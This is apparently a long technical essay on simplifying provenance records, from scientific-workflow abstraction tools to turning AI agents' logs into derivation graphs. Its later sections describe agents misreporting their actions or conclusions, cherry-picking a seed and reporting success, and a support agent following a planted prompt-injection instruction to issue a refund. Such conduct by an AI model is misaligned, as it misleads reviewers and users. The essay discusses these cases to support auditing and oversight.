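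The method works only if a group's dependencies are the same in every run, a property that Bao and colleagues call safety. In their example, a group can execute in two ways, and its output depends on its input in only one of them. The software has to label the input and output before the run has taken either path, so no label can be right in both cases. This limit applies to labels assigned in advance. For a finished run, software could follow the recorded dependencies instead.

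A harder requirement is that somebody must know the true dependencies of each basic module, which provenance software usually can't observe. In their experiments, Bao and colleagues used the structure of a real workflow with 112 modules, but they simulated its runs and, for their views, assigned the modules' dependencies at random. Their results show that labels take little space to store and are quick to compare, but not whether anyone can supply correct dependencies for a large workflow.

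### Editing a PROV graph directly

ProvAbs can simplify a PROV graph even if the recorded process had no workflow plan. Users write rules that give nodes sensitivity scores, such as a score of 7 for every activity that used data classified as secret or above. The tool then hides the nodes that are too sensitive for a particular recipient.

Replacing those nodes with a single new one could create cycles or links between nodes of the wrong types. ProvAbs prevents this in three operations:

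1. Closure adds every node that lies on a path between two selected nodes, so that no path leaves the group and returns.
2. Extension adds neighbouring nodes until everything at the group's edge has the same type as the replacement, either step or artefact.
3. Replacement puts one new node in place of the whole group and reconnects the links at its edge.

The first two operations can hide much more than the user selected. *Abstracting PROV provenance graphs* (Missier, Bryans and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that sells an intelligence report to a public agency and wants to hide three steps: two analyses and a final redaction. Each analysis produces an interim report, and another step consolidates the two into a master report, which the company redacts before delivery. The interim reports, the consolidation step and the master report all lie on paths between the selected steps, so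 hiding three nodes removes seven. To check whether the redaction had changed the findings, the agency would need to compare its own copy with the master report.

Missier and colleagues recognise this cost and propose a measure of it, residual utility. The owner gives each node *n* a utility *u*(*n*). If *V*ᵣ is the set of nodes that the user did not select for hiding, and *V*′ᵣ is the subset that survives, then

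RU = Σ*u*(*n*) over *V*′ᵣ ÷ Σ*u*(*n*) over *V*ᵣ.

Excluding people and organisations, the example graph has 14 unselected nodes, of which 10 remain. With equal utilities, the score is 10/14, or about 0.71. If the owner assigns utility only to the three lost reports, the score is zero. The score depends on someone deciding beforehand which artefacts matter, and it doesn't stop the tool from hiding those artefacts.

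The 2020 paper also outlines a way to hide fewer nodes. PROV has a general relation, "wasInfluencedBy", that can link nodes of any type. If it replaces "used" or "wasGeneratedBy" at the group's edge, the group doesn't need to be extended, so neighbouring nodes can stay visible. The reader sees more nodes, but the links between them are less specific.

Researchers disagree about whether ProvAbs is sound. Missier and colleagues say that every relation it introduces is justified by the original graph. Cheney and Perera reply that this is true only where dependency doesn't carry over from one link to the next. In the example with *x*, *y*, *p* and *q*, "the group generated *p*" and "the group used *y*" each correspond to a real link, but someone who follows both will wrongly conclude that *p* came from *y*. The 2020 paper accepts that new indirect paths can appear, but argues that the original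 graph justifies them. The objection is serious for a reviewer tracing an error, because tracing means following links in sequence.

ProPub applies the user's rules first, then looks for violations in the result and makes further edits to repair them. According to Missier and colleagues, a repair sometimes brings back a node that the user wanted removed, and ProPub can't always satisfy every rule. ProvAbs, by contrast, always removes the selected nodes and keeps the graph valid by removing others as well. ProPub also reports which constraints it gave up, for instance that it tolerated a false dependency to form a group, which gives a reviewer some warning of where the simplified record may mislead. Cheney and Perera found no such reporting in the other six systems they surveyed.

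### Why a record can meet all five conditions and still hide what matters

None of the five conditions requires any particular artefact to stay visible. Soundness and completeness apply only to artefacts still in the simplified record, so hiding an artefact removes every requirement about its dependencies. The other three concern the form of the graph and would hold equally well for a nearly empty graph.

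A record of the original flood workflow can meet the conditions and still contain very little. If all seven modules are put in one group, the record shows only the gauge file and the radar images going in, and the flood model and the chart coming out. Both outputs depend on both inputs, because Join combines the two sources before Fit and Plot use them. The record is therefore sound and complete. It also has no cycles, alternates steps with data and is valid under PROV. Yet it hides five of the nine artefacts, including the corrected levels, the rainfall table and the joined table, so a hydrologist could not use it to check the drift correction.

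Enforcing the conditions can reduce what a reviewer sees. ProvAbs hid the master report to keep the graph valid and free of cycles. In the text-mining workflow, the simplest way to remove the false dependency on the list of sentences would be to delete the author's bookmark, which would also hide the concatenated string.

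## The experiment in which the steps survived and the data did not

A grouping may meet every formal condition and still be useless, so it also matters whether it shows what a scientist would choose to show. In 2016 Alper and colleagues tested this on a workflow whose author had already grouped the steps by hand. They removed those groups, regrouped the steps with ZOOM and *Workflow Summaries*, and compared the results with the original design. They judged the results only as a way to report an experiment to other scientists.

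### How the comparison worked

The experiment used the text-mining workflow with the bookmarked string. It came from myExperiment, a public repository of scientific workflows, and its author was an experienced user who had submitted several others. The workflow takes a directory of PDF files and lists candidate terms that score above a threshold. It calls a web service to do the text mining and uses local scripts and XML tools to adapt the data between calls.

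Alper and colleagues flattened the workflow by removing the boundaries of its five sub-workflows, which put all 19 steps on one level. They then applied four policies. The first three use *Workflow Summaries*, so the team labelled each step with its function.

- Eliminate all: remove every adapter and connect the remaining steps with indirect links.
- Collapse all: merge every adapter with the step before it or, where that isn't possible, the step after it.
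- Collapse selected: merge only the adapters that build requests for a web service (with the step after) and those that extract results from its replies (with the step before).
- ZOOM: mark every analytical step as significant and let the algorithm form the groups.

To score each result, they followed the main path from the PDF directory to the list of terms. They counted the steps remaining on that path and checked how many corresponded to one of the author's sub-workflows. They also counted the ports remaining on the path and checked how many were visible at the top level of the author's design. Both scores measure precision, the share of steps or ports in the simplified version that the author had also chosen to show.

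| Policy | Steps that match the author's design | Ports that match the author's design |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate all | 5 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Collapse all | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| ZOOM | 5 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| Collapse selected | 5 of 9 | 4 of 8 |

All four policies kept the author's five steps, but three kept none of the data the author had left visible along the path.

The agreement on steps is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had used the labels and marks to identify the analytical steps for both systems, and the author had built one sub-workflow around each of those steps. Any system that keeps the identified steps would do well on this measure. The port scores are more informative because none of the policies specified which data to keep.

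### Why the boundaries fell on XML messages

A simplified section of a workflow between two web services illustrates the cause. Service A returns text wrapped in an XML message. One adapter unwraps the text, and another rewraps it in the form service B expects.

```
service A --> unwrap reply --> build request --> service B
           |                |                 |
       XML reply       plain text        XML request
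```

A scientist would want to report the plain text, but neither service reads or writes it. Whether a reader sees it depends on where the policy puts the boundary.

| Policy | Resulting steps | Data visible between the services |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by hand | A with unwrap; build with B | plain text |
| Eliminate all | A; B | XML reply and XML request |
| Collapse all | A with unwrap and build; B | XML request |
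| Collapse selected | A with unwrap; build with B | plain text |

Alper and colleagues conclude that several steps may separate a significant step from the output worth reporting. Elimination therefore does badly, because the data it leaves visible are those that go directly into and out of the significant steps. Because of its indirect links, it also leaves more data on the path than collapsing every adapter does.

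ZOOM and the collapse-all policy group adapters with nearby analytical steps, so where a group ends depends on which adapters it includes. In the real workflow, the first group under collapse-all appears to fetch a PDF document from the file system, so a reader would expect it to output the file's contents. It actually outputs an encoded copy of them inside an XML message for the text-extraction service. The description of the process is correct, but it doesn't match the output data. Alper and colleagues say that this mismatch would make automatic groupings of little use for reporting.

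The selective policy did better because it treats the two kinds of adapter differently. Its rule follows a practice the researchers had observed in many workflows, where scientists put a service in the same sub-workflow as the adapters that prepare its input and tidy its output. However, the path was longer, with nine steps instead of five, because adapters of other kinds stayed in the record as separate steps.

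A score of four ports out of eight may also understate how well this policy did. The score is the share of displayed ports that were also in the author's design, so it doesn't measure how many of the author's ports survived. Alper and colleagues don't report how many ports the author's own path had, but all three grouped versions have one port fewer than they have steps, as in a simple chain. If the author's five sub-workflows also form a chain, it has four ports, and the selective policy kept all of them along with four that the author had hidden. The scores of zero don't have this problem, because a version with no matching ports has missed everything the author chose to show.

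### How far one workflow can be trusted

The comparison covers only one workflow, in which web services do the main work. Such workflows often wrap and unwrap data, so boundaries have many chances to fall on an XML message. The port scores might be higher for a workflow whose local programs pass each other ordinary tables. The selective policy might also perform differently there, because its rule is about web services and would have little to act on. No one appears to have repeated the comparison on other workflows.

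The standard of correctness was also one person's design. Alper and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they had never found two people's designs for the same workflow, and that scientists used no other means of abstraction for reporting. Without two designs to compare, nobody knows how closely two scientists would have agreed. If a second scientist had matched only half of the first one's ports, the selective policy's score would look rather good.

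The author may have drawn some of the boundaries for reasons unrelated to reporting. In an earlier technical report, Alper noted that scientists also use sub-workflows to configure nested loops, organise a large diagram or make it look better. One alternative is to ask several people to summarise the same kind of record. *Empirical Insights into Analytic Provenance Summarization* (2024) describes a study that did this for visual data analysis. Participants reviewed records of earlier analyses in an intelligence scenario and then wrote summary cards about them.

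The scoring is also strict, counting an XML message that contains the right text as a complete miss, just like an irrelevant status code. A score of zero therefore means that the simplified record showed none of the artefacts the author showed, though it may still have contained their information in a less convenient form. That form is of little use to someone preparing a publication, but a reviewer who wants to know whether the extraction service dropped a page could open the message and check.

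These limits affect the numbers more than the explanation. In any workflow, a policy that considers only steps gives no reason to put a boundary between an adapter that unwraps data and one that wraps the data again. One test cannot show how often this makes a reader miss something important.

### Debugging and reporting need different records

ZOOM's two extra groups, which made the record longer, contain only adapters. ZOOM's soundness rule kept them separate because some data pass from the workflow's inputs to its outputs without going through one of the analytical steps, and a larger group would have hidden this. Most of this workflow's inputs are configuration parameters or implementation settings, which Alper and colleagues consider unimportant in a report.

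Someone debugging the workflow might want those settings, and the XML messages too. The messages are clutter in a publication, but if a service rejects a badly formed request, the request is the first thing to inspect. A grouping that scores zero for reporting could therefore be quite good for finding a fault, but the 2016 comparison did not test that use.

Alper and colleagues think the right conditions depend on the purpose, so they want systems that let users choose the conditions or that generate several versions under different combinations. They also think scientists must have the final say, because they are accountable for the data and workflows they report. They therefore suggest doing the grouping while the scientist designs the workflow, with software that could suggest groups based on how others had divided similar workflows. They propose this as future research and did not build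 it.

### Bookmarked artefacts

Scientists could already keep an intermediate artefact visible by bookmarking it, which meant making it an output of the workflow or sub-workflow. The text-mining workflow's author did this with the concatenated string.

Alper found the same habit in an astronomy workflow and called it "self-provenance collection". The users chose what to keep while designing the workflow, instead of searching the execution record afterwards. They also put descriptive details into the names of files and ports. The record is hard to search because it covers every artefact in equal detail and does not distinguish a finished visualisation from the address of a temporary file. Scientists treated the full record like a "core dump", the raw copy of memory left by a crashed program, and included it in their published bundles only in case someone needed to audit the exact steps.

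Bookmarking with extra outputs clutters the design. Alper recommended that the Taverna workflow system provide a proper bookmarking feature for steps and ports. Taverna could then show a shorter lineage, or list only the bookmarked items in its results panel.

Other researchers saw the habit as a defect. Cohen-Boulakia, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Distilling structure in Taverna scientific workflows*, call these connections "trace links" and describe them as useless, since Taverna's provenance record already tracks the same data. The links can also complicate a workflow's structure and, in particular, stop it from being series-parallel, the structure for which user views stay small. The researchers still advise against removing the links automatically, because removal changes the workflow's set of outputs, and a larger workflow that contains this one may rely on those outputs. They want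 the user to weigh the effects first.

They are right that bookmarks are redundant for storage, because the data remain in the record without them. But a bookmark also records someone's judgement that this artefact, out of hundreds, is worth looking at, and the execution record doesn't contain that judgement.

### Later tools that select data

Some later work on automatic summaries still focused on the process. *Utilizing Provenance in Reusable Research Objects* (2018) describes a method for summarising records that include system-level detail, in which a workflow of 12 nodes and 13 links becomes a graph of 146 nodes and 321 links. The method is meant either to hide common libraries and system programs so that the process stands out, or to produce a graph that resembles the original workflow. Neither aim involves choosing the data that a scientist would report.

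*Towards Automating Data Narratives* (Gil and Garijo, 2017) came closer with DANA, a prototype that writes text descriptions of a workflow's run. DANA uses annotations that rate how important each step, parameter and dataset is to the experiment. It produces six accounts of the same run, covering the execution, the data, the functions of the main steps, the dependencies between steps, the algorithms and the software. But to write the data account, DANA traces a result back through the record and discards every dataset that a step produced. Only the original inputs remain, so the joined table in the flood workflow would not appear.

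Gil and Garijo also asked students which accounts suited six imagined readers, including a novice programmer, a board of directors and a system administrator. In the 12 responses, students often judged the data and execution accounts too thin and the software account too detailed. They generally agreed only about the system administrator, for whom they preferred the most detailed accounts. The survey was small and asked students to imagine other people's needs, but its results fit the argument that one simplified record will not serve every purpose.

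Another approach is to describe the data well enough for people to select them later. *LabelFlow*, from the same line of research as the 2016 comparison, uses the workflow's record to attach scientific labels to artefacts, which a scientist can then use to pick out a subset. *Findable and Reusable Workflow Data Products* (Gaignard, Skaf-Molli and Belhajjame, 2020) argues that scientists should curate and publish intermediate data in their own right, partly so that others can reuse them without rerunning the workflow.

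*AiiDA 1.0, a scalable computational infrastructure for automated reproducible workflows* (2020) describes a system that keeps two layers of provenance, so it doesn't have to choose permanently between a full record and a short one. The data layer shows each calculation with everything it read and produced. The logical layer leaves out the intermediate results and shows only how the workflow got from its inputs to its final results. If a workflow adds two numbers and then uses the sum in a second calculation, the sum appears only in the data layer. A reader can start with the logical layer and look up missing values in the data layer, but this division doesn't identify which intermediate values matter most.

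Current workflow systems mostly leave that selection to people. Galaxy Project's *Hiding intermediate steps* explains that a Galaxy workflow shows all its outputs by default, and the user clicks an icon beside each dataset to hide it, so the reader gets too much data if nobody does this. Snakemake's reports automatically include running times, provenance and the structure of the workflow, but they include a result file only if the workflow's developer has marked it with a "report" flag, according to Snakemake's *Reports*. If no files are marked, the report has the steps without the results.

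The Snakemake flag is close to the bookmarking feature that Alper had asked for. It applies to a file instead of a step, and the developer can add a caption, a category and descriptive labels to tell the reader what the file is. If the files a step will create aren't known in advance, the developer can flag a whole directory and give a pattern for the file names, and Snakemake adds every matching file when it builds the report.

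## Turning an agent's log into a derivation graph

ZOOM and the other grouping methods start from a graph. A workflow system can supply one because its plan specifies which module feeds which. An agent's log gives only the order of the steps, which doesn't reliably show how they depend on each other. Two adjacent tool calls may be unrelated, and a call near the end may read a file created in the first minute.

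Assuming that every step depended on all earlier ones doesn't solve this problem, as Zhao (2026) shows in *GRADE*, which calls the assumption "full history". The assumption is partly true, since the model usually receives the whole conversation so far at each turn. But a run of *n* steps always gets *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 1,225 for 50 steps, so the graph contains no information beyond the number of steps. ZOOM would merge all the unmarked steps between two marked ones, because they would have the same marked steps upstream and downstream. A reviewer could get the same groups by cutting the log at the marked steps. A more useful graph needs to show the particular artefacts that each step used, which software can either record during the run or work out afterwards.

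### Recording links during the run

PROV-AGENT records them during the run. Souza and colleagues designed it so that an agent's work and ordinary computing tasks appear in one graph, and its classes extend the three in PROV:

| PROV class | PROV-AGENT classes |
|---|---|
| Activity | Campaign, Workflow, Task, AgentTool (one run of a tool), AIModelInvocation (one call to a model) |
| Entity | Prompt, ResponseData, DomainData (scientific data and decisions), SchedulingData (where a task ran), TelemetryData (processor and disk use) |
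| Agent | AIAgent, Person, Organization |

Besides PROV's usual links for use and generation, a "wasInformedBy" link connects a tool run to any model call it relied on, and a "wasAttributedTo" link connects each response to the agent. To capture this, a programmer adds a one-line marker above each tool's code to record its inputs and outputs, and puts a wrapper around the model to record the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) also describes adapters that monitor files, databases and message queues without changing the application's code.

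Souza and colleagues' example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of possible control settings and another task scores them. The agent's tool then prompts GPT-4o to choose a setting.

```
sensor data --> physics model, scoring --> control result, scores --+

|
decision for layer 1 -----------------------------------------------+--> agent's tool --> decision for layer 2

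|
prompt --> model call --> response                                  |
               |                                                    |
               +-------------------- informed ----------------------+
```

If the decision for layer 2 looks wrong, a reviewer can trace it back through the tool to the model call and retrieve the prompt and response. The reviewer can also find every later layer that the decision influenced, which matters because a print may have thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues ran such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. One query is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, but it returns the model's response, which may not be the real reason.

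A grouping method would need to change this graph slightly. The "informed" link joins two steps directly, so no path to the decision passes through the response. A method that requires steps and artefacts to alternate would have to reroute the link through the response. A more serious gap arises when the tool is a general command line, as it often is for coding agents, because the marker captures the command and its printed output but not necessarily the files it read. *Agent libOS* (2026) records more of this lower level, from the model call through system operations to the resources they accessed, and identifies missing evidence. It does not claim that its links show what caused an agent's choices.

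### Rebuilding links from a finished log

Many logs come from agents that nobody instrumented. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a prototype that builds a graph from such a log in four stages:

1. Each tool call becomes a step. Each identifiable item in its response, such as a file or a returned object, becomes an artefact that the step produced.
2. If a later call's arguments contain an identifying string of an earlier artefact, such as its file name, web address or storage ID, the system links the two. With *K*(*e*ⱼ) for the identifying strings of an artefact from call *j*, the link to call *i* exists when *K*(*e*ⱼ) ∩ refs(argumentsᵢ) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*.
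3. Weaker matches, such as shared values, search terms or column names, become candidate links.
4. A language model receives the draft graph and the candidates, and proposes edits. The system accepts only edits that refer to existing nodes, respect the order of events and link steps to artefacts.

Exact matches, candidates and the model's edits remain distinguishable, so a reader can check what each link rests on.

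Suppose an agent, instead of a workflow, does the flood analysis. It writes `levels.csv`, then `rain.csv`, and later runs a script with both names as arguments. The second stage links the script to both files, however many calls came in between. But if the script opens every table in the folder, its arguments contain neither name, so the rule misses both links. The rule also fails if the agent reads in one output that the gauge is 4 cm too high and passes that correction to the next call as 0.04 metres. It can also add unwarranted links, since a call that only checks whether `levels.csv` exists gets the same link as one that reads it.

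Agents also overwrite files, which ZOOM's design assumed would never happen. If the agent saves its corrected levels under the old name, both versions have the same identifying string, and the published rule matches both. For coding logs, Zhao links each access to the most recent earlier access to the same file. The rule in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It accepts a match only if the string occurs in exactly one tool output, so it would omit the link.

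Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics task about a hypothetical form of hydrogen. Related calculations are far apart in the log, but the graph shows how they connect. Several physical constants are used to calculate one intermediate value, the hyperfine constant, which is then used in two separate energy calculations that lead to the final frequency. A reviewer could see that an error in the hyperfine constant would affect both energies and the final frequency. Because the hyperfine constant is a number with no file name, its links in the graph are probably based on matching values, which are weaker evidence than a shared file name.

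### Merging steps across runs

Wu and colleagues' AgentTrails also builds a quotient graph. It merges matching steps from several runs so that a reader can compare them, whereas ZOOM merges different steps of one workflow to make it shorter.

The system describes each step by its tool, the structure of its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the original sources it traces back to. It scores the similarity of two steps as a weighted average, *S* = Σ *w*ₘ*s*ₘ, where each *s*ₘ compares one feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. It groups similar steps into clusters, and each cluster becomes one node. Links between clusters follow the same rule as in ZOOM's quotient graph, and the system stores which runs each link came from.

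In a gene-analysis example, Wu and colleagues merged the three highest-scoring runs of one task. The best run followed a short path from two cancer datasets to the final analysis, while the other two made extra calls outside that path.

Like grouping, merging can create false dependencies. Suppose one agent joins rainfall with river levels but plots only the levels, while another joins the levels from two gauges and plots the result. If the system merges the two joins, the graph will show a path from rainfall through the join to the plot, although neither plot used any rainfall data. The merged graph can also contain a cycle if two runs did the same operations in opposite orders. A reader can use the stored list of runs to check a suspicious path. Wu and colleagues don't discuss soundness, but they say the similarity measure and its weights still need tuning and evaluation.

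### Recording intent and inference

Even a correct graph of artefacts doesn't show why the agent took a step. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) argues that an agent should record its reasons as it works, because software cannot in general recover them from saved states. A saved state contains the messages so far, the framework's internal values and the tool calls. Vispute and Kadam also want to know why the agent chose each action, what it concluded from the result, how that changed its strategy, and which version of its plan it was following.

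In their example, an agent investigates failed connections to a database that runs on three servers. The agent looks up the database's network name, which resolves correctly. It then checks each server's listener, the program that accepts connections, and finds none running on the third. It changes its plan, examines that server and concludes that the server ran out of memory.

They see three obstacles to recovering *R* from *S*. Two agents might make the same listener check for different reasons, one because it is checking each layer in turn and the other because of a code in the error message. The tool's output contains the status of each server, but not the agent's conclusion that these statuses explain the failures. The agent may also never write down its decision to change the plan, or may phrase it differently from one run to the next. They therefore propose an Agent Execution Record,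 with fields for intent, observation and inference at every step, and a pointer from each revised plan to the step that prompted the revision.

AgentTrails' rules would miss much of this incident. The name lookup returned three network addresses, and the listener check had the argument "all nodes". These share no identifying string, so the rules would find no exact link between them. The next calls would probably mention the third server, but that gives only a weak match. The change of plan was the most important moment in the investigation, yet the rules would at best produce a candidate link for it, whereas the execution record identifies it directly.

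The argument is less convincing about what the agent really intended. The messages are part of the saved state, so two runs can have identical states only if the agents wrote the same thing, if anything, about their reasons. Software could extract any reasons they wrote down. If they wrote none, a compulsory "intent" field would produce a new statement, which Vispute and Kadam accept may be a rationalisation. The field does guarantee that every run has a statement in the same form. That is roughly what they claim, since they say that extraction is fragile, not logically impossible, but they have not yet measured how often it fails.

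The example also shows how a tidy record can mislead. After the first step, the agent records that all three addresses are responding, and its final verdict rules out a network fault because "all nodes" were "reachable". But the only tool it ran in that step was a name lookup, which finds a server's address without contacting the server. A reviewer who saw only the agent's fields would probably accept that the agent had tested the network, because the error is obvious only when those fields are compared with the tool's output.

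Vispute and Kadam propose checking the agent's account against independent logs of its tool calls, shell commands and file changes, which the agent cannot edit. In one case from their deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. Comparing the two records catches this kind of error, but it would not catch the mistaken conclusion about the network, because the agent reported that tool call correctly. They plan an evaluation that would include expert ratings of 50 randomly chosen steps, but have not yet run it.

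### Recorded links and inferred links

The survey by Wang and colleagues defines nine relations for agents' records, compares them with PROV and specifies how to obtain each kind of link.

| Relation | Nearest PROV term | Source of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Use: a step received an artefact | used | recorded |
| Generate: a step produced an artefact | wasGeneratedBy | recorded |
| Derive: one artefact's content is a transformation of another's | wasDerivedFrom | inferred, or stated by the agent |
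| Update: a new version replaces an old one in the same place | wasRevisionOf | recorded if the store keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
| Trigger: something caused a step to happen | wasInformedBy (weaker) | recorded if the software launched the step automatically, otherwise inferred |
| Depend-on: a step would have gone differently without something | used (weaker) | inferred |
| Invalidate: new evidence makes a claim or plan unusable | wasInvalidatedBy (ends an entity's existence) | inferred, or stated by the agent |
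| Support: one content justifies another | none | inferred, or stated by the agent |
| Contradict: two contents cannot both be true | none | inferred, or stated by the agent |

"Support" and "contradict" have no PROV counterpart because they depend on what the artefacts contain, while PROV describes how the artefacts were produced. A company filing that gives revenue of $2.1 billion supports the claim that revenue exceeded $2 billion, even if the agent never opened the filing. A claim can also derive from a passage that doesn't support it, as when an agent misreports what it read. To decide whether a passage supports a claim, someone has to read both and apply a standard of proof fixed in advance.

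Establishing a "depend-on" relation requires an experiment, such as removing an artefact and running the step again. *EDGE* (2026), which traces how one kind of error leads to another in agents' logs, tested some of its links by intervention. It had too few suitable logs to test them all, so it added others based on correlation alone. More detailed logging would not solve this, and Wang and colleagues advise spending money on making runs replayable and on human annotation instead.

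Most of what a reviewer wants to know is therefore in the inferred part of the graph. In *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), for example, software extracts the basic records by fixed rules, but a language model adds the "supports" links. AgentTrails' exact matches are between recorded and inferred. Anyone can recompute them from the log, but they show only that a string occurred twice.

Reviewers can also filter a graph by type of link. Wang and colleagues give an example with 20 links, in which an agent answers a question partly from a memory item that later proves false. Keeping only the links about content and evidence leaves seven. The method then adds four "support candidates", which mark paths by which content could have reached a claim, though nobody has yet checked the claim against that content. One of these shows an auditor that the false memory may have reached the final answer.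 But the filter removes a link that someone investigating the agent's actions would need, the one showing that a claim based on that memory triggered a tool call.

An agent may also act without supporting evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld decisive evidence from agents and found that they sometimes acted anyway. A graph of such a run should have no "support" link to the action, and a model that adds one because it seems plausible could hide the fault a reviewer is looking for.

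### Testing the accuracy of a graph

Nobody yet knows how accurate these graphs are. Wu and colleagues say there are no ground-truth benchmarks for the quality of reconstructed provenance. They have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs and call the early results promising, but report no scores. Zhao writes that no collection of agents' logs has large-scale labels for what each step relied on.

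Zhao tested the recovered links indirectly, using six collections of logs from coding, database and web tasks. If the links are real, they should help to predict which runs fail. Zhao compared the recovered graphs with rewired ones, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps but on different ones. The rewired graphs predicted failure about as well. The average difference in ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was −0.0003, and no collection showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. The test was not very sensitive, because the prediction used only four summary measures of each graph and rewiring could not change two of them.

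The memory-retrieval experiment by Wang, Ju and colleagues was more favourable to the links, and its task was closer to a reviewer's. The system had to find all the passages needed to answer a question about an agent's session, within a limit of 2,048 tokens. Adding the graph raised the share of questions with complete evidence by 5.6 percentage points, and by 12.8 points for questions that needed several separate facts. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the string-match links or rewired the graph. However, the sessions were synthetic and a language model wrote the questions. Dividing the log at the boundaries of tool inputs and outputs, instead of into fixed lengths of text, was also simpler and helped more, adding 14 points without any graph.

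## How the unit of grouping differs between agents and workflows

Even when an agent's log has been turned into a graph, a grouping method needs units to group. In a workflow, these are the modules. A module exists before the run, has named ports for its inputs and outputs, and does the same job in every run, so a scientist can mark it as significant or label its function and reuse that choice later. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and a second attempt at the same task may take different steps in a different order. *AgentPProf* (2026), which describes a tool for profiling long agent runs, notes that the logs of these runs lack both stable task identifiers and a task hierarchy.

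*TrajectoryDB* (2026) describes agent logs as a hierarchy in which sessions contain turns, turns contain steps, and steps contain messages, although a log is no longer a single sequence when an agent launches sub-agents. But these levels follow the exchange of messages, so one turn may cover part of a task or several small tasks.

Function labels are also harder to apply to agents' actions. In *Workflow Summaries*, a label belongs to a module and holds for every run. In *AgentLens* (2026), which grades the runs of coding agents, opening a test file is exploration if the agent hasn't edited anything yet, but may be verification after an edit. *AgentLens* therefore tracks which files the agent has changed and labels each occurrence of an action separately, as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning).

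Agents also fail, backtrack and repeat steps. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), a tool that turned 3,973 coding runs into graphs arranged by phase, reports an average deduplication rate of 14.7%, ranging from 9.6% to 28.2% across eight combinations of agent and model. Merging repeated steps saves space, but if the agent ran the same test twice, a reviewer may need to know that it failed the first time.

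Finally, an agent's step may produce only a thought. A decision to abandon an approach can determine the rest of the run without creating a file, whereas a workflow module that passed on no output would have no purpose.

### A nine-step log in three groups

In the following invented log, an agent tests whether a new training method beats a baseline accuracy of 72.0%. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so training with a different seed gives a slightly different score.

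| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | reads the data | |
| S2 | writes a cleaning script | |
| S3 | runs the script | D1, a clean file; D2, a notice that 412 of 2,000 rows were dropped |
| S4 | tests seed 1 | D3, a score of 71.2% against the 72.0% baseline |
| S5 | decides to try more seeds | |
| S6 | tests seeds 2 to 5 | D4, all the scores |
| S7 | picks seed 4 | D5, its score of 73.1% |
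| S8 | plots the score | D6, the plot |
| S9 | reports success | D7, the report |

The natural groups are S1–S3 (clean the data), S4–S7 (test the method) and S8–S9 (report the result). As in the flood workflow, an artefact stays visible if it passes between groups or is the run's final output.

```
S1-S3: clean --D1--> S4-S7: test --D5--> S8-S9: report --D7-->
```

The reader sees a clean file, a score of 73.1% and a report of success. Every dependency shown is real, and the record meets all five formal conditions. But it omits the dropped rows, the failed first test, the full scores, the cleaning script and the plot, though the report may reproduce the plot.

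Each of the three missing results is relevant to the conclusion. The script discarded more than a fifth of the data. If the discarded rows were the difficult ones and the baseline used all the rows, the comparison was unfair. The first test shows that the method can do worse than the baseline.

The full scores matter because picking the best of five seeds favours the new method. If the method were only as good as the baseline, with scores normally distributed around 72.0% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of five would average about 73.2%, slightly more than the score the agent reported as a success.

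A reviewer might try to recover this evidence by marking the two decisions, S5 and S7, and letting ZOOM form the groups. This requires treating the text of S5 as an artefact that S6 uses. S5 is the nearest marked step downstream of S4, so S4 joins its group and D3 disappears. S6 joins S7's group for the same reason, which hides D4. S8 and S9 also join S7's group, because S7 is the nearest marked step upstream of them, and D5 disappears. Of the seven numbered artefacts, only D1 and D7 remain. The evidence for each decision is hidden because it came from the step just before, which the algorithm merged with the decision.

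Marking S4 and S6 as well would bring back D3 and D4. No choice of marks would reveal D2, the notice, because no later step used it. A rule that kept every unused artefact would keep the notice, but also every other message the agent ignored. The notice was in the model's context, so counting everything there as used would also keep it, but would bring back the uninformative full-history graph.

### Five candidate units

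Researchers have built tools around several kinds of unit, and each would show something different in the invented log.

| Unit | Where a new unit begins | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call with its result | at each call | all the results, in almost as many units as steps |
| Phase of work | where the objective changes | D1, D5 and D7 |
| Decision | where the agent could have acted differently | S5 and S7, with D3 and D4 if the view includes what each decision relied on |
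| Claim with its support | at each statement in the report | D7, D5 and perhaps D4 |
| Type of reasoning behaviour | where the reasoning changes direction | S5 as a change of course, without the results |

Tool calls are the easiest units to find because the log already pairs each call with its result. However, a harmful call may only carry out an earlier decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. A reviewer who blames the tool call misses the agent's decision to issue the refund, one step earlier.

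The decisive step may look even more ordinary. In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a coding agent opened a test file at turn 3 and noticed the relevant tolerance setting. At turn 7 it changed one line, and the fix passed its hidden tests. When the researchers restarted the run at turn 3 and had the agent open the documentation instead, it failed. They therefore credit the success to opening the test file rather than to the edit, but warn that one pair of runs can't establish the cause. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that a step with almost no direct effect can have a large total effect by changing what the agent chooses to do later. Finding such steps requires rerunning the agent, which a reviewer with only a finished log usually can't do.

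Most tools that shorten whole runs use phases. *Marathoner* (2026) has a language model summarise runs in phases, with instructions to start a new phase when the agent's main objective, strategy or type of work changes substantially. AgentPProf divides a run wherever the agent's responsibility changes, then divides each part again until every part reads as one coherent piece of work. In its example, a session about building a deployment system splits into deploying branches and diagnosing an authentication problem. In both methods, the model or person doing the grouping judges where the boundaries go.

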